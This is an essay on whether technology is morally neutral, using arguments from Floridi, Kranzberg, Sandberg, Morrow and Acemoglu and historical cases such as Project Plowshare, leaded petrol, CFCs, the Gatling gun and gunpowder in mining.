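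The Ethics Centre's *Violence and technology* describes a shotgun that a criminal cut down and used for murder, and that police officers later cut up, leaving no trigger to pull and no barrel to aim. Nobody can shoot anyone with the pieces, though they would weigh about as much as the gun did. Pitt is right that we can't weigh this difference, but it is still physical.

Affordances may also affect what people want to do. Santa Clara University's *Time to re-think a bad slogan* accepts that people, not guns, do the killing, but suggests that having a gun can gradually incline its owner to act in certain ways. If so, design affects q as well as b and h. The philosopher David Morrow develops this possibility into an argument about incentives.

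### Floridi's good and evil vectors

In his essay on OEB Insights, Luciano Floridi introduces the *double-charge thesis*, his alternative to neutrality, by comparing two balls at rest. One is at rest because nothing is pushing it, and the other because equal forces are pushing it from opposite sides. (Floridi calls these neutral and static equilibrium, which is not quite how physicists use the terms.) The balls look the same, but if one of the opposing forces weakens, the second ball will start to roll.

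Floridi holds that no technology is morally neutral. People always design things for some users and some purposes, and within some culture, so even the choice between chopsticks and forks reflects certain values. He concludes that every technology has a good "vector" and an evil one, which push in opposite directions. In his view, people who call a technology neutral because it has both good and bad uses are mistaking a balance of these forces for their absence.

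Floridi thinks designers can make the forces unequal. Swords lean towards evil, though a sword can defend an innocent person. Ploughshares lean towards good, though someone could use one as a weapon or melt it down to make a sword. The machine in Franz Kafka's story *In the Penal Colony*, which slowly kills a prisoner by carving his sentence into his skin, is an extreme case of leaning towards evil. Floridi gives no method for measuring the forces, but they correspond fairly well to b and h.

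If Floridi is right, the strict reading of the proportionality claim is wrong, because b/h varies between technologies. Suppose a pocket knife and a bayonet have blades of the same length and sharpness, so that each has a power of 10. To use invented numbers, let b = 0.8 and h = 0.2 for the pocket knife, and b = 0.2 and h = 0.8 for the bayonet. Then b/h is 4 for the pocket knife and 0.25 for the bayonet, even though they are equally powerful.

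| Share of good use (q) | Net value of the pocket knife | Net value of the bayonet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | −7 |
| 60% | 4 | −2 |
| 90% | 7 | 1 |

When 60 per cent of use is good, the pocket knife does more good than harm and the bayonet does more harm than good, although the two are equally powerful and people use them equally well. Use alone therefore does not determine whether a technology does net good or net harm. Design also matters because it sets the share of good use needed to break even, which is 20 per cent for the pocket knife and 80 per cent for the bayonet. Use still matters a great deal, since bayonets do net good above that share and pocket knives do net harm below it.

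Floridi mentions microwave ovens with a switch that stops them when someone opens the door. If two ovens have the same wattage but only one has this switch, they heat soup equally well, but the one with the switch is less likely to injure anybody. The switch reduces h without changing b or the power, which should be impossible if the ratio is the same for every technology.

However, a door switch mainly prevents accidents, and deliberate misuse is harder to prevent by design. Floridi also mentions "smart guns", which fire only for verified users. These could stop a toddler or a thief from shooting someone, but not an owner who has decided to commit murder. A gun that could not wound anyone would be useless for self-defence. Designers can make a microwave oven safer without making it less useful because nobody wants the radiation outside the oven, whereas people who buy guns want the ability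 to shoot.

Designers also have to know what to guard against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early in a technology's development, people can still change it but can't foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, investors and users depend on the technology, so it is hard to change. Floridi's thesis gives designers much responsibility, and Collingridge's dilemma suggests that good intentions will often not be enough to meet it.

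People may also disagree about which way an existing technology leans. According to Floridi, the European Union's AI Act treats facial recognition as likely to bring more risks than advantages, but other countries could reasonably reach a different view. He adds that several designs may be equally good compromises, so there need not be one right answer. This seems fair, but it makes the vectors harder to use as evidence. If two governments can disagree about which way the same cameras lean, the lean probably depends partly on the police forces that will use them.

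### Whether digital technologies lean towards good

Floridi goes further and says that digital technologies, including AI, lean much more strongly towards good than towards evil. He compares them to a Swiss Army knife rather than a bayonet. He accepts that their misuse is obvious and frequent, but says we should treat it as an exception to correct.

Frequent misuse would not refute this claim. If each good use of a technology does nine times as much good as each misuse does harm, the technology does more good than harm whenever more than 10 per cent of its uses are good. People could misuse it 80 per cent of the time and it would still do more good than harm. But we would need a reason to believe the ratio is close to nine. Floridi's essay contains no data on this, and the Swiss Army knife example illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

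He adds the qualification that digital technologies are a force for good "when properly designed". This makes the claim easier to defend but less interesting. A bayonet can be properly designed for killing people, so "properly" has to mean something like "for good ends and with care". He is then close to saying that technologies lean towards good when people successfully design them to, which is also true of ploughs and bridges.

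Individual digital products also seem to lean in different directions. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals found that software it had built to search for medicines needed little change to search for poisons. Heyndels discusses a Hewlett-Packard camera that caused controversy in 2009 because it followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, so its benefit depended on who was in front of it. Digital technology includes everything from spreadsheets to spyware, so some of these differences should average out, which makes a strong overall lean in either direction less likely. Floridi may be right, but the essay gives little reason to expect it.

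*It's not how you use it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a similar view of design but reaches a gloomier conclusion about AI. It argues that the important choices are made during design, and that by the time others have the product it is usually too late. The post compares AI developers to people who send a crew to another planet without first working out how the crew will survive there. It grants that "it's just how you use it" was mostly true of technologies that do not act by themselves. The post and Floridi disagree about whether AI leans towards good or harm, but neither measures its benefits and harms, so neither offers evidence that could settle the question.

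### What would make a technology bad under any use

In *Objectively evil technology*, Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, considers how far a technology can lean towards harm. Sandberg was responding to the writer George Dvorsky's list of ten technologies that should never exist, which includes weaponised pathogens, machines that can suffer and virtual prisons. Sandberg proposes that a technology is objectively evil if it predictably and substantially increases existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. It is also evil if it predictably causes a significant increase in death, suffering or other bad things. In both cases, the technology must also lack "commensurate benefits".

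Sandberg admits that much depends on that last condition. He cites United Nations figures of 15,000 to 20,000 deaths a year from landmines and about 1.2 million from road traffic, which is 60 to 80 times as many. Yet he thinks one can argue that landmines are evil, while cars may do enough good to outweigh the deaths. If so, the number of people a technology kills is a poor guide to whether it leans towards good or harm.

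Sandberg considers adding that the harm must be intentional, which would match how many people think about weapons, since landmines are meant to harm and cars are not. But this condition would excuse too many inventors. Richard Gatling said he had invented his gun to make armies smaller and so reduce deaths from combat and disease, and Sandberg says that Dr Guillotin believed his machine would reduce suffering. Heyndels gives intentions a larger role, but mainly asks what values an artefact embodies, while Sandberg asks what will happen if people build it. Sandberg's question is more useful for estimating b and h.

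A technology can meet these criteria without being bad under every possible use. Sandberg allows that a dangerous technology may be acceptable if its users are reliably responsible, or if a safeguard arrives before it does. To find the stronger condition, suppose that everybody has good intentions, so that q = 1. The earlier formula with side effects, in which s is the harm that comes with each unit of good use, then becomes V = P(b − s), which is negative only if s is greater than b. A technology is therefore bad under every possible use only if its best uses do more harm than good. If b is greater than s, some share of good use is high enough to make the technology worth having, even if no real population would ever reach it.

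Very few things meet this condition. Kafka's machine does, assuming that torturing prisoners to death has no benefit. Biological weapons are a more realistic candidate for an artefact leaning far towards harm. Nuclear explosives are a useful case because the United States spent well over a decade trying to find good uses for them.

### Project Plowshare

In 1958, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The name comes from the passage in Isaiah about beating swords into ploughshares, which Floridi also quotes. The Nevada National Security Site (2023) traces the concept to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, the reasoning was that nuclear explosions released energy relatively cheaply. Planners hoped to use them to dig canals and harbours,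 cut roads through mountains, and break up underground rock to release oil and gas.

Between December 1961 and May 1973, the programme carried out 27 tests with 35 explosions. The first, Gnome, had a yield of 3 kilotons, equivalent to 3,000 tons of TNT. Pell (2023) recounts in *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives* that several hundred people gathered in New Mexico to watch. Engineers had designed the test to contain its radiation, but minutes later a radioactive cloud came out of the shaft, and officials had to close a road and wash down cars. The following year, the Sedan test in Nevada explored whether nuclear explosions could dig harbours and canals. Its yield was 104 kilotons, about seven times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

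None of the large excavation projects went ahead. Project Chariot, a plan to blast a harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska, mainly produced a 1,200-page environmental study. The physicist Edward Teller, the programme's most prominent supporter, told Alaskans to drop him a card if their mountain was in the wrong place. The Atomic Energy Commission called the site remote from human habitation, but an Inupiat community lived 48 kilometres away and hunted caribou on the land. Ecologists funded by the commission confirmed that radioactive material could pass from lichen to caribou, and then to the people who hunted them.

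In 1964 Congress authorised $17.5 million for a study of a new canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The researchers estimated that digging it with nuclear explosives might require up to 30,000 people to leave their homes. The fallout was also hard to predict. In a 1965 test called Palanquin, radioactive debris rose about 2,500 metres and nearly drifted into Canada, where it could have breached the treaty banning such releases across borders. In 1970 the canal commission advised against planning on nuclear excavation being available.

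Natural gas was more promising. Engineers planned to set off an explosion deep in dense rock so that gas could flow through the cracks. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program* reports that the Gasbuggy test of 1967 increased gas production six to eight times. In 1969, by Pell's account, the Rulison well in Colorado produced as much gas in a month as the region normally did in six years. But the explosions had contaminated the gas with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that the engineers could not filter out, and the companies never sold any of it. In the last test, Rio Blanco, three explosions in one shaft produced separate cavities instead of the single connected one the engineers wanted.

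By 1974, the three gas tests had cost about $82 million. The Department of Energy says the gas would have paid back only 15 to 40 per cent of the investment, even after 25 years of production. Meanwhile, companies were developing hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with pressurised fluid and leaves no fallout. Public opposition was also strong. When an energy company proposed a nuclear gas-storage cavern in Pennsylvania, the local newspaper announced jobs for two to four men in its headline, and 4,600 people signed a petition against the project. The Department of Energy dates the end of Plowshare to 1975, while Pell and the Livermore laboratory give 1977.

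Plowshare had some success. *Summary of U. S. PNE experience*, a report from the Livermore laboratory, concludes that the gas tests showed the method was technically feasible, but not that it could be profitable. It also concludes that the programme had not shown large-scale nuclear excavation to be technically or economically feasible. These benefits were tiny for explosions of this size, since a bomb of the same yield could have destroyed a city.

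The strict reading does not easily explain this. Measured by explosive yield, these devices were enormously powerful, and so was their potential for harm. If their b/h were the same as for ordinary explosives, which quarries and mines use every day, their potential benefits should have been enormous too. They weren't, partly because people had other ways to get gas and dig holes. A technology's benefit is what it adds to the next best option, and most of Plowshare's projects would have added little, whereas an army that wants to destroy a city in seconds has no comparable alternative.

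The engineers tried to change the tilt. By the Department of Energy's list, 15 of the 27 tests were for developing devices, six were for studying excavation and three were for gas. Many of the devices were meant to be cleaner or better suited to excavation. The engineers produced two special designs but could not remove the radiation. The designs also stayed close to those of weapons, which is why the commission had at first decided to run the whole programme in secret. This suggests that designers can do less to change an artefact's tilt when the part that makes it dangerous also makes it useful.

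Plowshare is an imperfect test, however, because politics and public fear helped to end it, and more research might have found better uses. The Soviet Union went much further. Nordyke (1998), in *The Soviet program for peaceful uses of nuclear explosions*, counts 122 explosions for 13 applications. Over half of the explosions served two industrial purposes, one of which was making caverns in salt to store gas condensate. Nautilus' *How nuclear explosions were used to save the environment* describes a gas-well fire that had burned for 33 months despite Soviet engineers trying every conventional method to put it out. They then set off a nuclear bomb underground to pinch the well closed, and the fire went out 23 seconds later.

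Nuclear explosives do have some good uses, particularly when nothing else works. Some people also argue that nuclear weapons prevent wars by deterring attack. Anyone who accepts this will put b much higher, because the main benefit would then come from the weapons and not from canals or gas. Plowshare shows that the *civil* benefits did not keep pace with explosive power, at least in the United States, but it does not show whether deterrence is worth the risk.

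### Kranzberg's first law

The historian Melvin Kranzberg argued against both the neutrality of technology and its having a fixed moral character in his first law: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He explains in *Technology and History* (Kranzberg, 1986) that technologies often have effects far beyond their immediate purposes, and that the same technology can have quite different results in different circumstances.

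Kranzberg's main example is the insecticide DDT. Farmers used it to increase harvests, and public health workers used it to kill insects that carry disease. When scientists found that it also harmed birds and fish, Western countries banned it, since they could afford slightly more expensive alternatives. India could not, and kept using it, mainly against malaria. Kranzberg cites World Health Organization figures that DDT use in the 1950s and 1960s cut malaria cases in India from 100 million a year to 15,000, and deaths from 750,000 to 1,500. Even if other measures contributed, the benefit was far greater than in a country with little malaria.

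The chemical was the same in both places, so its design can't explain the difference. As with Plowshare, the benefit depended on the problem people had and the alternatives available to them. This limits how much Floridi's designers can control. A chemist can choose how long an insecticide lasts in the soil, but not how many mosquitoes carry malaria in the country that buys it. Any single figure for a technology's tilt towards good or harm therefore applies only to a particular place and time.

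Kranzberg also describes a design change that moved the harm elsewhere. To stop smoke from falling on nearby communities, American companies built smokestacks hundreds of feet high. The sulphur dioxide combined with water vapour high in the air and fell as acid rain, which polluted lakes and killed forests hundreds of miles away. Anyone who measured only the air beside the factory would have concluded that the new design was better.

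In *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018), Eric Schatzberg complains that Kranzberg's explanation of the law amounts to little more than the familiar idea that actions have unintended consequences. Schatzberg prefers to think of technology as a kind of human activity, like the older "mechanical arts", and takes the law to mean that this activity is full of human values, both good and evil. That would answer Pitt, who looked for values in objects such as bricks rather than in the activity of bricklaying, but it changes what "technology" means.

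On either interpretation, the law leaves open which way a particular technology leans, how far, and whether the balance changes as the technology becomes more powerful. However, Kranzberg remarks that many problems arise when people use an apparently benign technology on a massive scale, and DDT is also an example of this.

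## Whether incentives decide how a technology is used

DDT did different amounts of good in India and in Europe because people in the two places had different problems and alternatives. Someone who thinks incentives decide everything would go further and say that prices, laws, rivalry and institutions determine what people do with any technology, and so set the share of good use, q.

Doctors use fentanyl to relieve severe pain, and dealers sell the same molecule on the street. The columnist Matthew Yglesias writes in Slow Boring that selling it openly in city centres is bad, and that it would be worse if every shop stocked it and companies advertised it nationally. He thinks most technologies are useful only because of the safeguards and ways of coordinating people around them.

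### Who chooses the direction

Incentives may also affect which technologies people invent. In *Power and Progress*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson argue that societies choose the direction of technology, and that people with political power and prestige do most of the choosing. Caprettini (2023), in *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress*, explains the thesis by comparing technology to a car. Acemoglu and Johnson think society can steer it, while technology's enthusiasts and opponents both tend to assume that society controls only the accelerator and the brake.

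One of Acemoglu and Johnson's examples is the spread of watermills and windmills in medieval Europe. The mills raised output, but landowners could force peasants to work, so the landowners kept the gains and helped pay for cathedrals. Henry Ford's car factories turned out better for workers. Ford's machines replaced some manual work, but mass production also created new jobs in design, administration and machine operation, and trade unions bargained for higher wages. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) criticises the American tax code, which it says now favours companies that automate work over companies that hire people.

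Most of these examples are about who receives the gains from a technology, which is separate from whether it does good or harm. For example, a mill grinds more corn even if only the landowner profits from it.

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) reviews evidence that is more relevant to the second question. Between 1986 and 1993, the US government protected the makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits, recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants and began paying the full cost of flu vaccination for older people. Clinical trials of the affected vaccines became about 2.5 times as likely. In the car industry, higher fuel taxes led companies to patent more electric and hybrid technology and less combustion engine technology. When the Union navy blocked cotton exports from the American South during the Civil War, British inventors produced many new machines for spinning Indian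 cotton, but no more weaving machines than usual.

Incentives can also steer inventors away from what would do the most good. Acemoglu compares 71 medical technologies and finds that a dollar spent on prevention bought about 60 per cent more healthy life than a dollar spent treating people who were already ill. But companies specialising in treatment charged about 170 per cent more than their marginal costs, compared with 46 per cent for companies specialising in prevention, which gave inventors more reason to develop treatments. Acemoglu calls these estimates suggestive, and the division between the two kinds of company is rough.

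This is good evidence that money influences which technologies exist. It is weaker evidence about q, because a country can pay for vaccine research without changing how anyone uses the vaccines. If incentives decide which products companies develop, they also influence b and h across a whole field.

In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economist Noah Smith objects that the book contains no example of a government or union pushing a company towards a different technology to benefit workers, and so no evidence that companies have a "menu of technologies" to choose from. The fuel taxes seem to answer part of this objection, since they changed what carmakers invented, though the aim was to protect the climate. Acemoglu also cites a study of German labour reforms that reduced protection for workers. Companies there then produced fewer automation inventions, presumably because labour had become cheaper.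 So companies do choose between technologies, but this example is discouraging for anyone who wants both to protect workers and to reduce automation.

Smith's objection about foresight is harder to answer. Some leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists grew. If neither inventors nor officials can tell which inventions will create more work than they destroy, society may be able to steer technology without knowing which direction to choose. Smith also objects to the book's definition of power as the ability to achieve one's objectives. Under this definition, whoever gets what they want must have had power, so the claim that the powerful choose can never be false.

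The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing the book in the TLS (2023), thinks the technology itself sometimes makes the difference. Spears, bows and arrows gave weak people a better chance against strong ones than clubs had, which helped spread power more equally in prehistoric communities without anyone planning it. He also notes that the wages of western European peasants rose substantially after the Black Death, when labour was scarce, although landowners wanted to keep them low. The rise in wages counts against the idea that elites decide, but not against the idea that incentives do, because scarcity is itself an incentive.

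### How an invention changes what decent people do

Seabright treats the technology and its surroundings as separate causes. Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, argues that they are connected, because a new technology changes people's incentives.

Morrow argues against a precise version of the neutrality thesis. It holds that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users don't know what they are doing or have "vicious" preferences, meaning ones we should condemn them for having. Morrow counts all other preferences as minimally decent, including ordinary failings such as being unwilling to make major sacrifices for strangers all the time. To refute the thesis, he needs a case in which decent, well-informed people use an invention and make things worse.

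He starts from the idea that an invention reduces the money, time or effort needed to do something. A theatre lover who lives three hours from New York may prefer the local amateur production to a Broadway show. If a new train cuts the journey to an hour, she may start going to Broadway. The invention has changed her behaviour, though her tastes are the same and nobody has forced her.

The same thing can happen when the cheaper action hurts other people. Suppose that ten people can each take an action that gains them 3 but causes a loss of 1 to each of the ten, including themselves. Each person is better off by 3 − 1 = 2 if they act, whatever the others do, so all ten act. Each then gains 3 but loses 10, and ends up at 3 − 10 = −7.

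| Number who act | Result for each person who acts | Result for each person who doesn't | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −7 |
| 5 | −2 | −5 | −35 |
| 10 | −7 | – | −70 |

Nobody wishes anyone harm, and all ten may fully understand the table, but a person who stops while the other nine continue drops from −7 to −9. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

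Suppose that before the invention, the same action took so much effort that it brought a gain of only 0.5. Acting would have left a person with 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so nobody did it and everyone stayed at 0. The invention made the action easier, which raised the gain to 3 and moved the whole group from 0 to −7. A law could move the group back to 0 by charging each person 2.5 for acting, because they would again expect −0.5 and would leave the invention alone. The invention and the charge both change what a person expects to gain by acting, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is the real cause of what people do.

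In the earlier formula with side effects, this loss belongs to s, the harm that comes with good use. Everyone is pursuing a harmless benefit, so q = 1 and better intentions can't raise it, but each action produces a benefit of 3 and side effects of 10. If the invention were twice as powerful, with a gain of 6 and a harm of 2 to everybody, each person would end up at 6 − 20 = −14. The loss grows with power, as the proportionality claim predicts, but bad use doesn't cause it.

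Morrow's main example is fishing. Industrial equipment makes it easy to catch so many fish that a large population cannot recover, which is difficult with traditional boats and nets. A crew that holds back while the others overfish loses income this year and doesn't save the fish. Morrow thinks nuclear weapons create a similar problem for governments, because the great powers are all in more danger if they all build them, but a country could become a great power by building its own if nobody else had any.

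Inventions can also leave impatient people worse off. Learning an instrument is frustrating at first and rewarding later, whereas television is entertaining immediately. Once television is available, someone who gives too much weight to the present may watch it instead of learning an instrument, even though learning the instrument is the better activity.

A defender of neutrality could reply that selfishness and impatience are vices, so the users are to blame. Morrow answers that morality does not require people to make large sacrifices that would achieve almost nothing, and that impatience is more of a weakness than a moral failing. Even if both were vices, nearly everyone has them. He thinks that calling inventions neutral because saints would use them well is like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on the human body's vulnerability to it. This is a convincing argument about how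 to predict a technology's effects, but it less clearly settles who deserves blame, especially when a few users could have organised a solution and chose not to.

Morrow also sketches how to include people who have some bad desires and some conscience. If acting dishonestly causes a person 4 units of guilt, they will refuse a dishonest gain of 3 but accept one of 5. An invention that raises the gain from 3 to 5 therefore leads them to act dishonestly even though their character hasn't changed, and q falls.

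### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Drivers who used leaded petrol were in much the same position as the ten people in the example. Each got a better engine and breathed in only a little of the lead from their own exhaust. The companies that sold the fuel had much more to gain. According to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and du Pont were the main developers of tetraethyl lead, an additive that makes engines more powerful and efficient. General Motors and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation.

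They could not plausibly say that nobody knew of any danger. Rosner (2026) points out in *Manipulating Science Manipulating Us* that lead was already a known industrial poison, and five men died at a New Jersey refinery in October 1924. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who predicted in a speech the following April that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". By the 1970s, almost all the world's petrol contained lead.

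Sales of leaded gasoline stopped at times during the 1920s. But in *'Gift of God'*, Rosner and Gerald Markowitz describe how officials and scientists came under pressure to play down the hazards to protect the growing car and petrochemical industries. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, the industry also financed sympathetic scientists, and its executives falsely claimed that there was no alternative. Alcohol also stops engines from knocking, but any distiller could sell it.

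*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed limiting lead in gasoline for health reasons in February 1972. The official who wrote the rule struggled to find scientists who would oppose the industry by supporting the rule in public. In the 1990s, when New Zealand was phasing out lead, the additive manufacturer Octel ran newspaper advertisements there with the headline "Unleaded petrol and cancer". *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* notes that the advertisements described lead as a natural toxin, like sugar and salt, and that the energy minister began to waver in late 1994.

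Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, have a similar origin. Thomas Midgley, who had discovered the effect of tetraethyl lead at General Motors, also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. Du Pont became the largest producer. CFCs were safer than the gases in earlier refrigerators, which could poison people or catch fire. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* calls adopting CFCs the same error as adopting leaded petrol. This seems unfair to the people who introduced CFCs, because nobody suspected that the chemicals damaged the ozone layer until 1974. That year, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight would break CFCs down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone.

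| | Leaded petrol for cars | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 1922 | about 1930 |
| First serious warning | 1924–25 | 1974 |
| First US limits | 1973 | 1978 |
| Phase-out in rich countries | largely between the 1980s and 2000 | 1996 |
| Phase-out worldwide | 2021 | 2010 |
| Time from warning to worldwide phase-out | about 96 years | 36 years |

The collective-action problem was harder for CFCs than for leaded petrol. Lead does most of its damage near the road, so a country that bans leaded petrol gets most of the benefit itself. But every country shares the ozone layer, so a country that gave up CFCs on its own would pay the whole cost of replacing them and receive only part of the benefit, while its competitors kept using them.

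The Montreal Protocol of 1987 changed this calculation. Industrial countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Because the limits applied to all of them, none had to fear being undercut by the others. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which made refusing to join expensive. Poorer countries had more time to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

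The treaty also changed what was profitable. Du Pont had spent years disputing the evidence and opposing regulation. Substitutes existed or were in development, but they cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were still available. Once the rules applied to all producers, a company with the skill to make substitutes could expect a large market for them. In 1988, Du Pont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce those as well.

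A treaty does not always change incentives this much. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban. No treaty like the Montreal Protocol covered leaded petrol. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used it in 2002, when the UN began a campaign against it. The campaign paid for improvements to refineries and overcame resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. UNEP estimates that the end of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

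A treaty in 1930 might not have saved the world ninety years of leaded gasoline, because CFCs were easier to replace than lead. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, whereas removing lead meant changing refineries all over the world. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 also gave the public an alarming image of the damage, while lead poisoning, as Henderson had warned, would be gradual.

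Nielsen suggests a general rule that fits both cases. Markets supply safety well when unsafe products harm customers quickly and the customers can see the cause. Airlines, for example, lose passengers and enormous sums of money after crashes, and deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets do badly when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on other people. If this is right, a technology's physical effects partly determine its makers' incentives, because a product's chemistry determines how soon it causes harm and whether that harm falls on the buyer or someone else.

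### Gatling's arithmetic

The inventors had much the same intention in both cases, to make better engines and better refrigerators. Richard Gatling had a more ambitious hope, to save lives by making armies smaller. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* quotes a letter he wrote twelve years after the American Civil War. In 1861, he had watched soldiers leave Indianapolis and come back wounded, sick or dead, and most of the deaths were from illness and exposure. His answer was a gun that could "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred".

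The arithmetic is correct. An army of 10,000 that adopts such a gun could send 9,900 men home and fight as well as before, but it could also keep all 10,000 and fight like an army of a million. A general whose enemy has the same gun can't safely send men home, even if he wants to. If both sides reduced their armies together, they would be no less secure against each other and would save many lives. This is another collective-action problem, and Gatling's good intentions did not solve it.

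Gatling's prediction about what the gun could do was fairly accurate. In 1882, 370 British troops with a few Gatling guns took Alexandria and held it for four days against thousands of people. A small force had done the work of a large one, but in an invasion. Three years earlier, in a war against the Zulus, one gun had killed 473 men in a few minutes. By the First World War, armies had replaced Gatling's design with fully automatic guns. Both sides had these guns and enormous armies, and men died in huge numbers attacking each other's positions.

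We may also doubt how much Gatling wanted to save lives. He gave that explanation long after he invented the gun, when he had a business to defend, and during the war he had offered the gun to the Confederacy and to foreign governments. His company sometimes sent operators abroad who demonstrated it by firing on a customer's enemies. But if he was sincere, he is an even better example of an inventor who could not control the outcome.

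### Telling the two causes apart

Separating the effects of technology and incentives requires comparing the same technology under different incentives and different technologies under the same incentives. The example of the ten people can illustrate both comparisons. Suppose that engineers design a cleaner version of the invention, which still gives each user a gain of 3 but causes each of the ten people a loss of only 0.2 per use, and that a government can charge users for the harm they do to others and share the money equally. The charge is 9 for the original version, which nobody then uses, and 1.8 for the cleaner one, which everyone still uses. Each person's final result is as follows.

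| | No charge | Charge for harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | −7 | 0 |
| Cleaner version | 1 | 1 |

The charge is worth 7 to each person with the original version and nothing with the cleaner one. The cleaner version is worth 8 more than the original without the charge and 1 more with it. So no single share of the outcome is due to incentives, just as no single share of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Someone who studied only the left-hand column might conclude that design decides nearly everything, and someone who studied only the top row might conclude that incentives do.

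Smith offers a real comparison of the first kind. Acemoglu and Johnson say that textile machines left most British workers no better off in the early Industrial Revolution. But when China and Bangladesh built clothing industries with descendants of the same machines, incomes there rose fast, and in Bangladesh they have tripled since 1990. If both accounts are right, the machines can't explain the difference. However, the cases are two centuries apart, and Chinese factories could sell to a much richer world. The difference may also be smaller than it appears, because Smith cites estimates that British wages grew by about 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820, while output per worker grew by about 16 per cent.

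For the second kind of comparison, Morrow imagines two versions of a website about political candidates. If the site is hard to use, mainly well-funded interest groups will use it, while an easier version will also attract some ordinary voters. The public and its motives are the same in both cases, and only the design differs. Researchers could run this as an experiment, which they can't do with machine guns or refrigerants.

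To tell whether incentives shaped a technology or the reverse, historians usually have to find cases in which the incentives changed for reasons unrelated to the technology, as when a naval blockade cut off Britain's cotton. These cases tend to be brief. Gunpowder allows a much longer comparison because China and Europe both had it for centuries, with very different results. The economic historian Philip Hoffman attributes the difference largely to military rivalry.

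## Gunpowder: one technology with different results in Europe and China

The proportionality claim concerns what a technology *could* do. Gunpowder was one of the most powerful inventions of its time, and the fact that people used it mainly for war for centuries doesn't show that its potential benefit was small. It could always have broken rock in mines, but Europeans had it for about three hundred years before anyone is known to have used it successfully for this.

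### From alchemy to cannon

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal. Saltpetre supplies oxygen, so the powder can burn in a closed space, where it quickly produces hot gas. The gas can burst a sealed container or drive a projectile out of a tube with one open end.

Chinese alchemists came across mixtures like gunpowder by the ninth century, while looking for elixirs. One of their texts warns that some people had burned their hands and faces, and even the house they were working in. Reed College dates China's first experiments with gunpowder weapons to the tenth century. A Chinese military manual of 1044 gives recipes, and in 1132 the defenders of a besieged city used fire lances, tubes on poles that sprayed flame. By the late thirteenth century, Chinese craftsmen were making metal guns. Fireworks were the main peaceful use of gunpowder for a long time.

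The Mongols encountered gunpowder when they attacked China and, according to Family Tree Magazine's *History Matters*, helped spread it west. The English friar Roger Bacon described it in 1267, and Europeans had cannon by the 1320s.

### Blasting rock

Before miners had explosives, they broke hard rock by lighting fires against it until it cracked. This was slow and smoky and used a lot of wood, so miners had a strong reason to want something better.

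The first known attempt to use gunpowder in mining failed. *Anfänge der bergmännischen Sprengtechnik in der Steiermark*, a history of early blasting in the Austrian region of Styria, describes a 1573 report about Giovanni Battista Martinengo, who wanted to lease mines from the Republic of Venice. He tried to break open the mountain with powder, gave up after several failures and disappeared. The Austrian interior ministry (BMI) also mentions a miner in Saxony who supposedly blasted rock in 1613.

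The first documented success came in February 1627 at Schemnitz, now Banská Štiavnica in Slovakia, when Caspar Weindl set off a charge underground in front of the mine's shareholders. The Austrian sources date this to 16 February, but The Slovak Spectator's *Discovery made hard mining work more efficient* (2017) quotes a historian at the local mining museum who gives 8 February. Weindl, a former soldier from Tyrol, may well have learned about powder in the army.

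The method spread quickly. It reached Graslitz in Bohemia from Hungary in the same year, according to a mining handbook of 1700 cited by Ludwig (1986). German miners brought it to Britain in 1638, according to Family Tree Magazine. Deacon explains in *Fuse works and the perils of powder* that it greatly sped up the digging of shafts and tunnels in Cornwall, where miners supposedly first used it in the 1670s. Many of the explosions were uncontrolled, because miners had no reliable fuse until William Bickford invented one in 1831.

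Miners were slow to adopt gunpowder partly because they had to work out how to use it. CIM Magazine, a Canadian mining publication, suggests that they began by stuffing powder into natural cracks, and only later learned to drill a deep hole and plug its mouth so that the gas could not escape. Powder was also expensive, because about three-quarters of it was saltpetre, which workers had to scrape off walls or grow in special beds. A king besieging a city might think this a reasonable expense, but a miner who could burn wood instead might not.

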